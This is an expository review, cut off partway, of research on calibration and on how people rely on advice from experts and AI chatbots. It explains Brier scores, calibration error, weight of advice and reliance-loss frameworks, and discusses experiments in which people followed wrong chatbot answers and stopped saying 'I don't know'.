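# Expert Calibration and Reliance on Experts and AI Systems in Decision-Making

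## What does it mean to rely on a source more than it deserves?

People base many decisions on advice from doctors, financial forecasts and, increasingly, AI systems. Psychologists have long studied how well people judge the accuracy of their own answers (calibration) and how far they change those answers when someone else offers one (advice-taking). Researchers who study human–AI decision-making draw on both, because an AI system may express more confidence than its accuracy supports, and its user may follow it too readily or not readily enough. Relying too much and relying too little are the same kind of error, because in both cases the person ends up with a wrong answer when a right one was available.

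A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and thinks the lesion is benign. An AI classifier then reports, with 80% confidence, that it is malignant. She can order a biopsy or stay with her first view. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) re-analysed ten datasets of such choices, two of them from dermatologists judging possible skin cancers. In the dermatologist's case, the classifier is the adviser, the source that gives an answer, and she is the decision-maker, who makes the final decision. A senior colleague could also be the adviser.

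If all that matters is getting the right answer, she should follow whichever is more likely to be right about this lesion, the classifier or her own judgement. She relies on the classifier more than it deserves when she follows it even though her own judgement was more likely to be right. She doesn't know either probability, so she has to estimate both from what she knows about the classifier and about herself.

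### Reliability, calibration and discrimination

Reliability is how often a source is right on a stated kind of question, so no source has a reliability "in general". If a classifier is right on 85% of sharp photographs from one hospital, its accuracy on blurred photographs from another clinic may be quite different.

Calibration is the match between a source's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, under which a well-calibrated source is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy. The eleven language models in that study averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, so they were overconfident by nine points. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who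 predicts every coin toss with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their predictions are useless.

What the coin-caller lacks is discrimination, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong, whatever the average level of confidence.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser gives ten answers at 90% and seven turn out right. The gap is 0.1 for each right answer, which squares to 0.01, and 0.9 for each wrong one, which squares to 0.81.

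(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

That is exactly what anyone would score by saying 50% to everything. Now let the adviser give the same ten answers at 70%:

(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21

The adviser has learned nothing about the questions in between. The same seven answers are right and the same three are wrong. The difference of 0.04 is pure miscalibration, and it equals the square of the gap between 90% and 70%. For any group of answers that share one level of confidence, the score splits in this way:

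Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Statisticians call the first term the "reliability" component, an unlucky name, since it measures calibration and has nothing to do with how often the source is right. A decision-maker who knows about the gap can remove it herself, by reading "90%" as "70%" whenever this adviser speaks. (Ten answers are thin evidence for doing so. An adviser who really is right 90% of the time will still get seven or fewer right in about 7% of such sets of ten.)

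Relabelling does not reduce the remaining 0.21, but getting more answers right does, and so does sorting the answers by how likely they are to be right. Suppose the adviser gives five of the ten answers at 100% confidence and all five are right, then gives the other five at 40% and two are right. Accuracy is still seven in ten and average confidence is still 70%, but the score drops to 0.12. This improvement is called discrimination. If the decision-maker would be right on 60% of the doubtful five by herself, she can follow the adviser on the first five, use her own judgement on the rest, and expect eight right answers instead of the adviser's seven. She could not do this if the adviser said 70% for every answer, because she would not know which ones to doubt.

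A low Brier score therefore does not show that an adviser is well calibrated. An adviser who always claims certainty but is right nine times in ten scores 0.10, which is better than the perfectly calibrated adviser's 0.21 only because the overconfident adviser is right more often.

Expected calibration error isolates the calibration part. It sorts the answers into bands of confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the band:

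ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N the total. Michael and colleagues use ten bands and add an eleventh for answers given at exactly 100%, so that claims of certainty do not disappear among the merely confident ones.

Ten answers given at 90% confidence with seven right have an expected calibration error of 0.20, and so do ten answers given at 50% with seven right. The formula takes absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, which is why Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately. In that measure, however, errors in opposite directions cancel. If an adviser gives half of its answers at 90% and half at 50%, and is right on 70% of each half, its overconfidence is zero but its expected calibration error is 0.20. Neither measure captures discrimination, so an adviser who gives 70%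 for every answer and is right 70% of the time gets a perfect zero on both.

Advisers and decision-makers can learn about these quantities in several ways, and the differences matter for the experiments on remedies. Outcome feedback provides the correct answer after each judgement. Performance feedback compares someone's confidence with their accuracy over many judgements, showing, for instance, that answers given with 90% confidence were right 70% of the time. A track record is a scored history of a source's past answers to a stated set of questions, read mainly by the decision-maker.

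### Trust, reliance and the adviser experiment

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a decision-maker does with advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, distinguish the two because a person may have to rely on a system that she does not much trust. The attitude does carry some information about behaviour, but a trust questionnaire is a weak substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation between people.

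Researchers observe this kind of over-reliance with a procedure that psychologists call the judge–advisor system. The participant answers a question alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant whose final answer matches the advice was persuaded by it or already agreed with it. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments use this two-step order. A few show the advice together with the question, some of them as one part of a larger study.

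Where answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a participant who first estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, sees advice of 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The participant moved halfway to the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of zero would mean that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of one that the participant adopted it. Participants occasionally overshoot the advice, and researchers commonly record those cases as one.

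If one's own estimate and an adviser's err independently and neither leans high or low, the best weight to give the advice is the variance of one's own errors divided by the sum of both variances. An adviser as accurate as oneself deserves a weight of 50%, and one with half the error variance deserves two thirds. People typically give less. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality, which is still slightly below the 50% that an equally accurate adviser deserves.

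*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the typical mean weight given to advice in such studies at 0.3, but cites a warning from the psychologists Soll and Larrick that such a mean can hide a mixture of strategies. If seven people ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the mean is also 0.3, even though none of them combined the advice with their own judgment.

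When the answer is a choice, such as biopsy or no biopsy, researchers count cases instead of calculating weights. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations, and researchers disagree about how to label them. Under the older scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe, participants over-rely whenever they end up accepting wrong advice, even if they had given the same wrong answer before seeing it. Schemmer and colleagues objected in 2023 that such a case shows only that two errors overlapped. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) follows them and counts only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, because agreement gives no clear signal of reliance.

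Here, over-reliance means following wrong advice when one's own answer was right or doubt was warranted. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice and keeping a wrong answer. Researchers cannot easily tell from the two-step experiment whether doubt was warranted, so in practice they count the cases where the first answer was right. Schemmer and colleagues instead measure how often participants avoid these errors, using two definitions that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the participant switches to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the participant keeps the first answer.

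### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 questions with several possible answers. The AI is right on 70, the person on 20, and neither on 10. The person switches to the AI's answer on 63 of the 70 questions the AI got right and on 16 of the 20 the person initially got right. The person also switches on 8 of the 10 questions both got wrong, which cannot affect the score.

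| Who was right | Cases | Follows the AI | Keeps own answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 70 | 63 | 7 | 63 |
| The person | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 87 | 13 | 67 |

Under-reliance is 7 in 70, or 10%, and over-reliance is 16 in 20, or 80%. The person ends with 67 right answers. Never following the AI would have given 20, always following it 70, and choosing correctly between the two answers every time 90. The person would therefore have done better by always following the AI, even though the over-reliance rate would have been 100%. Someone who saw only the 80% figure would miss this and conclude that the person accepts whatever the AI offers and should resist it more.

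The thirteen refusals explain the result, because they saved four right answers and lost seven. When the two disagree, the AI is right three and a half times as often as the person (70 against 20), so a refusal helps on average only when the evidence favours the person's answer by more than three and a half to one. This person's doubts do carry some information, since they lead to a refusal in 20% of the cases where the person was right and in 10% of the cases where the AI was right, but that ratio of two to one is too weak to overturn the odds in the AI's favour.

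Whether the same habits make a good policy depends on the adviser. If each side were right in 50 of the 100 disagreements, a person who followed the AI in 90% of the cases where it was right and 80% of the cases where the person was right would get 45 + 10 = 55 right answers, compared with 50 from always following the AI or always ignoring it. If the AI were right in 20 and the person in 70, the same rates would give 18 + 14 = 32 right answers, compared with 70 from always ignoring the AI. An over-reliance rate of 80% can therefore accompany a slightly poor policy, a good one or a very poor one. Many people do follow wrong AI advice, and the rate is worth reporting, but the rate alone does not show that their policy is bad.

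Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the same point by separating two ways to grade reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the adviser could be expected to outperform the decision-maker, given what the decision-maker knew. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the AI in a rare case where it errs has over-relied by the outcome standard but acted sensibly by the strategy standard. They also imagine two loan applications, identical on paper, for which the AI gives the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice was appropriate in only one case by the outcome standard, even though nobody could have told the two applications apart.

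Grading reliance by outcome can also overrate people. Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who are right 80% and 50% of the time alone. Both get help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but they can check its answers perfectly. They accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, so their reliance is practically perfect when graded by outcome. Yet with the AI's help, Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

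Strategy grading seems the better standard for judging a person's conduct, but it leaves open the hard question of what information the expectation should be based on. If the person in the example considers only past performance, they should always follow the AI, which means they can never outperform it. To do better, they need information that varies from case to case. Fok and Weld mention photographers who leave their camera's automatic exposure on but override it in snow, where they know it errs.

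### Two sources of loss

The 100 disagreements give conflicting evidence about whether the person relies on the AI too little or too much, a conflict common in the experimental literature. The person does worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance. But compared with perfect selection, the person lost 23 answers, 16 by accepting wrong advice and only 7 by refusing right advice, which suggests too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed this contradiction in published studies and traced it to how reliance is defined. The usual counts do not separate how often people follow the AI from which cases they choose to follow it in.

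Their framework begins with the reliance level, the probability that the decision-maker goes with the AI given that the two disagree. In the example it is 0.87. It then compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always the AI or always the person: 70.
- The benchmark is the best score that a perfectly rational decision-maker could reach by choosing case by case: at most 90.
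- The constrained benchmark is the best that such a decision-maker could do if obliged to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The last is what the real person scored: 67.

The constrained benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI 87 times. They would follow it in the 70 cases where the AI is right and in the 10 where neither the AI nor the person is right, since following makes no difference there. The remaining 7 must come from the 20 cases where only the person was right, which leaves 13 correct decisions in that group. The score is 70 + 13 = 83.

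The 23 missing answers fall into two groups. Reliance loss is the 7 answers lost by following the AI too often, which takes the total from 90 to 83. Discrimination loss is the 16 answers lost by following it in the wrong cases, which takes the total from 83 to 67. (Discrimination here means the decision-maker's ability to tell good advice from bad. Elsewhere it refers to how well an adviser's confidence separates the adviser's own right answers from the wrong ones.) The split depends a little on how the person handles the hopeless cases, but discrimination loss always accounts for at least 14 of the 23. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between baseline and benchmark, here 20, to put experiments with different tasks and payments on one scale.

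Measuring results in points scored, money or lives, rather than comparing reliance levels, has the further benefit of showing when a gap in reliance doesn't matter. If neither the AI nor the person has any idea of the answer, every reliance level does equally badly, so a 50-point gap between the actual and ideal levels makes no difference to the result. The framework also works with any scoring rule. For the dermatologist, missing a cancer is worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy, so a scoring rule that reflects this could make it right to follow a malignant reading that is probably wrong.

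The benchmark of 90 may be too high, because a person can reach it only if something in the case or in the AI's output shows who is right. Otherwise, the rational score falls back to 70, the person's real shortfall is 3 answers, and the remedy is to follow the AI more. Experimenters seldom know what score the available information allows, so Guo and colleagues compute an upper bound by treating every outcome in the data as foreseeable, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best response for each group. Their main results use the upper bound, which tends to overstate the ideal decision-maker's score and therefore the loss they attribute to poor discrimination. They report that their conclusions also held under the lower bound.

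That caution applies to their re-analysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with AI advice. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations of the advice brought no improvement. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and very little from following it too often, so training that only made these participants more sceptical would have barely helped them.

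Berger and colleagues reach a similar separation by way of signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a signal from noise. They treat right advice as the signal. The hit rate is how often people follow right advice against their own view, and the false-alarm rate is how often they follow wrong advice. From these come two numbers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

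c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal curve. The first, d′, measures the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who cannot. The second, c, measures general readiness, and is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to refuse it.

The person in the example, with rates of 90% and 80%, has a d′ of 0.44 and a c of −1.06. Across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, people took right advice against their own view in 34% of cases and wrong advice in 20%, which by the same arithmetic gives a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of +0.63. The person in the example leans towards accepting advice and the people in the datasets lean towards rejecting it, but they are about equally able to tell good advice from bad.

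A single score for "appropriate reliance" can rise even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations in ordinary language help people use AI advice, and found gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in appropriate reliance. When the advice was wrong, however, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI, and there was no sign that this effect was stronger when the AI was right.

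## How far does people's reliance on AI advice exceed its accuracy?

Before chatbots, researchers usually found that people moved too little towards an adviser's view, as in the experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. It makes people's judgments less accurate when the adviser is good, but it also limits the damage from bad advice.

Early research on advice from computers produced conflicting results. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. Both results are now mainly of historical interest for this question, because the algorithms studied made forecasts and estimates for one narrow task.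 A chatbot answers almost any question in fluent prose and gives reasons, and people can ask it before they have formed a view.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which people solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known item of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

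In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had a chatbot on the page (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model) that they could open or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

Participants opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After opening it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Only about half of the answers they saw were right, but they followed about 86% of them, so by this measure reliance exceeded accuracy by about 36 percentage points.

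But the 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before showing them the chatbot's. Many who gave its wrong answer would probably have made the same mistake without it, since that answer was always the tempting one and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

People's accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's effect, because who had access to it and when it was right were both random. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, but these figures include puzzles on which they didn't open it. If they did as well on those puzzles as people working alone, they solved about 92% of the puzzles on which they got right advice and 19% of those on which they got wrong advice. By this estimate, right advice raised the number of correct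 answers by about 46 per 100 puzzles, and wrong advice lowered it by about 27.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which is deliberately delegating part of a task, as with a calculator. Across all three experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the 73.2% as surrender, but final answers don't show how much thought people gave them, and some of these participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

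In Shaw and Nave's study, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed the chatbot's wrong advice less often, and those who expressed more trust in AI followed it more often. The finding about trust is hard to interpret because the trust questions came after the puzzles, and having just relied on the chatbot may have led people to report more trust.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who opened the chatbot at most once, the time limit cut accuracy from 51.5% to 34.0%. Among those who opened it more often, average accuracy fell less, from about 50% to 42%. So people in a hurry had some reason to use even this chatbot, but its regular users solved only 12.1% of the puzzles it got wrong when they had the time limit.

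### How often the AI has to be wrong

The main objection to this kind of experiment is that the researchers decide how often the AI errs. Shaw and Nave made their chatbot wrong on half of the puzzles, so their results describe how people respond to errors and reveal nothing about how common errors are. The results can still be used to estimate what would happen with a better or worse chatbot. If people behaved as they did in the first experiment whatever the chatbot's reliability, and the chatbot were right on a share p of the puzzles, their accuracy would be:

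accuracy with access = p × 71.0% + (1 − p) × 31.5%

| Chatbot is right on | Working alone | With optional access | Copying every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 43% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 70% | 46% | 59% | 70% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% | 90% |

In the experiment, the chatbot was right on about half of the puzzles, and access to it raised people's average accuracy from 46% to about 51%, even though they followed most of the wrong advice they saw. Access would have left average accuracy unchanged if the chatbot had been right on about 36% of the puzzles.

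If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, the same people would score 67%. That is much better than working alone but 23 points worse than copying every answer, and about 18 of those points would be lost because people didn't open the chatbot. Those who did open it would follow about 91% of its advice, close to its accuracy. So the same habits look like heavy over-reliance when the chatbot is wrong half the time and under-reliance when it is wrong 10% of the time.

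This is only a rough projection. People would probably open a better chatbot more often and might check its answers less. A real chatbot's errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the tempting wrong answers Shaw and Nave chose.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Outside a test, people can often decline to answer, which may be the best choice when they know little. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people do so when AI advice is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to invent them. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash,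 got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

In the first experiment, people could send each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers recorded earlier from the model. The third experiment introduced payment for half of the participants, who earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The fourth added a reminder of these terms to every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in many search engines.

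| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third (812) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth (843) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
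| Fifth (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth (853) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The effect is large and appears in every experiment. With AI advice, people almost never answered "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. The advice also reduced the number of right answers. Without payment, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI. So on about 18 of every 100 questions, the advice replaced an answer that people would otherwise have got right, rather than filling a gap in their knowledge.

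When AI advice is good, over-reliance is hard to distinguish from sensible delegation, so Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI gets wrong. They argue that because the advice was almost always wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers.

That argument only works if people are judged by outcomes. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and they got no feedback that would have told them. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right about films 80% of the time, and only vaguely remembers the uniform, has good reason to take its answer. In Fok and Weld's terms, the participants over-relied by the outcome standard but may have acted reasonably by the strategy standard. Their expectation may also have been reasonable. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to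 three newer models in July 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others.

The experiments don't show whether people overestimate AI systems in general or were just unlucky in the questions they got. Marcoccia and colleagues could have helped settle this by asking participants beforehand how often they expected the AI to be right. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. If they do, that would mostly be an improvement, because they would be replacing "I don't know" with right answers.

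### What payment and feedback change

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that the availability of AI would weaken this effect. The second part of the prediction failed in all three experiments with payment. Payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by a few percentage points, roughly equally with and without AI, although not all of these increases were statistically significant. Payment also made people use the AI less. They requested its advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions in the third experiment, down from 5.44 without payment, and on 4.53 in the fourth, down from 5.27. Among people with access to AI, those who were paid gave more right answers than those who were not, as the table shows, but still far fewer than people without AI.

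Paid participants lost more money with AI than without it. In the fourth experiment, those with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got the remaining 76% wrong. They gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, so they lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without AI. Someone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing. Under these terms, answering is worthwhile whenever a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI put their confidence at 73.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. They were right to answer given that confidence, but the confidence was misplaced.

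In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave combined payment with outcome feedback. About half of the 450 people recruited online earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

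Payment and feedback made people much better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2) but not much more sceptical overall (c, their general readiness to accept advice, moved only from −1.0 to −0.8). They still followed wrong advice more often than not. Berger and colleagues use the same two measures, but the figures here include cases where the person already agreed with the chatbot, so they aren't comparable with those from Berger and colleagues' datasets.

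Payment and feedback together worked much better here than payment did for the film questions, probably in part because people can check a puzzle by thinking about it. On a single puzzle that participants had to solve without the chatbot, those with payment and feedback scored 64.2% and the others 42.4%. Effort helps much less with remembering the colour of a cartoon turtle. Among people without AI, payment raised accuracy on the film questions by five points in one experiment and not at all in the other two. Feedback may also have helped by letting people discover that the chatbot made mistakes. Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed.

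The extra effort also removed the benefit of having this chatbot. With payment and feedback, people solved 63.3% of the puzzles when they had access to it, about the same as the 64.2% they solved without it. Without payment and feedback, access had raised the share solved by about seven percentage points. An adviser that is right half the time is useful to people who would otherwise be right 42% of the time, but much less useful to people who would be right 64% of the time.

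### Confidence after taking advice

People should become more confident when a reliable adviser gives them an answer. But in these experiments, confidence rose more than accuracy did, and sometimes it rose while accuracy fell.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people working alone rated their overall confidence at 65.3% and people with the chatbot at 77.0%. Accuracy was only about five points higher with the chatbot, so overconfidence rose from about 20 points to about 26. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not noticeably less confident. The third experiment measured confidence puzzle by puzzle and found no detectable difference between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong. However, people's more confident answers were still more likely to be correct.

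The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger on the film questions. Without AI or payment, Marcoccia and colleagues' participants averaged 29.6 on the confidence scale and got 28% of the questions right, so as a group they were well calibrated. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10%, which increased overconfidence from about 2 points to about 66. The size of that gap depends on the choice of questions, since the same confidence would have looked justified if the AI had got them right.

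Much of what people ask chatbots for has no right answer, unlike puzzles and film questions. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to write plans for four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Everyone who received advice saw the same text from GPT-4. In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see it. Those who asked for it had started with more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. Afterwards they were more confident in the AI, while people who had declined the advice were more confident in themselves.

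People in that study chose whether to receive advice, so the advice may not have caused the changes. In the second study, Colombatto and colleagues decided at random who among 300 people would receive it. Receiving the advice raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. This suggests that advice can make people feel more capable, but the question about self-confidence was ambiguous. It asked how confident people had been in planning the event, and someone who had planned it with help could reasonably have rated their confidence in the combined effort.

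Some of the extra confidence was unwarranted. Colombatto and colleagues had deleted one important step from each piece of advice before showing it. People who obtained or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check it thoroughly and missed the important information. A long plan can easily seem complete. The omission also differs from the errors in the other experiments because there is no false statement to notice, so the reader has to think of what is missing.

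### What carries over to daily use

The harm from wrong AI advice in daily life depends on how often the AI is wrong about the questions people bring to it, how often they follow it when it is wrong, and how often they would have been right without it. The experiments provide estimates of the last two for puzzles and film trivia, but not of the first, which varies most between models and kinds of question. The 80% from Shaw and Nave and the fall from 36% to 6% in "I don't know" therefore do not show that people are usually misled when they consult a chatbot.

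It seems safe to conclude, more narrowly, that most people will accept an AI's plausible wrong answer, and feel more confident than before, when they cannot easily check it and nothing warns them. This probably also applies to advice people never asked for, since in the fifth film experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically and the result was the same.

In an experiment on investment choices, AI advice helped people substantially when it was correct but could steer them strongly in the wrong direction when it was biased (University of Bayreuth, 2026). Participants chose between providers, one of which was always cheaper overall, and earned more if they chose well. Some decided alone, while others had help from an AI chatbot, a chatbot affiliated with a bank, or a human financial adviser. The researchers controlled whether the advice was correct or biased.

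Daily use differs from all these experiments in ways that could increase or reduce overreliance. People can look for a second source, and they sometimes find out that an answer was wrong. They also learn over months which questions a chatbot handles well, whereas the participants had a few minutes. But people usually aren't paid to be accurate in daily life, and they may stop checking after a long run of good answers. If models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones might be harder to spot. None of the experiments followed people for long enough to determine the net effect.

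### People who would rather ask a human

Surveys often find that people dislike taking advice from AI, even though they readily follow it. Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, measured both preference for AI advice and its influence in the same people. Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report on their paper in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, describes a series of experiments with more than 1,250 participants. Asked whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI, most participants chose a human. They then made an investment decision with real money at risk, received a recommendation from a randomly chosen adviser, and could revise their decision. The researchers found no difference between human and AI advice in how much participants changed their decisions.

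This is evidence that disliking AI doesn't protect people from bad AI advice. It doesn't show that they relied too much on either adviser. If they discounted the AI's advice as heavily as people usually discount each other's, the two advisers' equal influence would mean they relied too little on both.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even sharper contrast between the advisers people chose and the advice they followed. In three paid experiments, 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Seeing interim investment results weakened the preference for ChatGPT's advice, because the results distracted people from the quality of the recommendations.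 Feedback helped on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where it shows whether an answer is right. But a good investment can lose money for a while, so feedback on its performance may lead people away from good advice.

People who avoid a good adviser from the start under-rely on it, even though they never reject any of its advice. Experiments that assign the adviser can't measure this. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to act on it, but rated AI advice as equally valid when they were only evaluating it. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) reports a similar preference among 3,600 Americans who saw stock market predictions from human analysts, AI systems or both.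 Preferring the human analyst is a mistake only if the AI's predictions are better, which the preference alone doesn't show.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which some customers received investment advice from an AI alone and others received advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved. If the two kinds of advice were about equally good, then customers who would have followed the banker but ignored the AI were responding to the source rather than the quality of the advice.

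The clearest under-reliance is in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, where people took correct advice against their own view in only 34% of cases. Differences in procedure can explain why the rate was 92.7% in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Berger and colleagues count only cases where the person disagreed with the advice, whereas many of the people who followed Shaw and Nave's chatbot would have given the same answer without it. The chatbot users had also chosen to ask, presumably more often when they were unsure.

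Reliance may also depend on whether people answer before they see the advice. In the two-step procedure they do, so changing their answer means admitting a mistake. A chatbot user can ask before forming a view. If this explains part of the difference, the same person could discount an AI's advice after answering alone but accept it almost automatically when asking first. Researchers could test this with Shaw and Nave's puzzles by requiring half of the participants to write down an answer before the chatbot opens.

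## How well do human experts and AI systems know when they are right?

People taking advice often have only the adviser's stated confidence by which to judge whether a particular answer is good. The usefulness of that confidence depends on the adviser's calibration and discrimination. Psychologists have measured both in many professions, and computer scientists now measure them in language models.

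### Professions compared

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) lists corporate executives, clinicians, oncologists and geopolitical forecasters among the professionals researchers have found to be overconfident. The usual exceptions are meteorologists, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who have excellent calibration.

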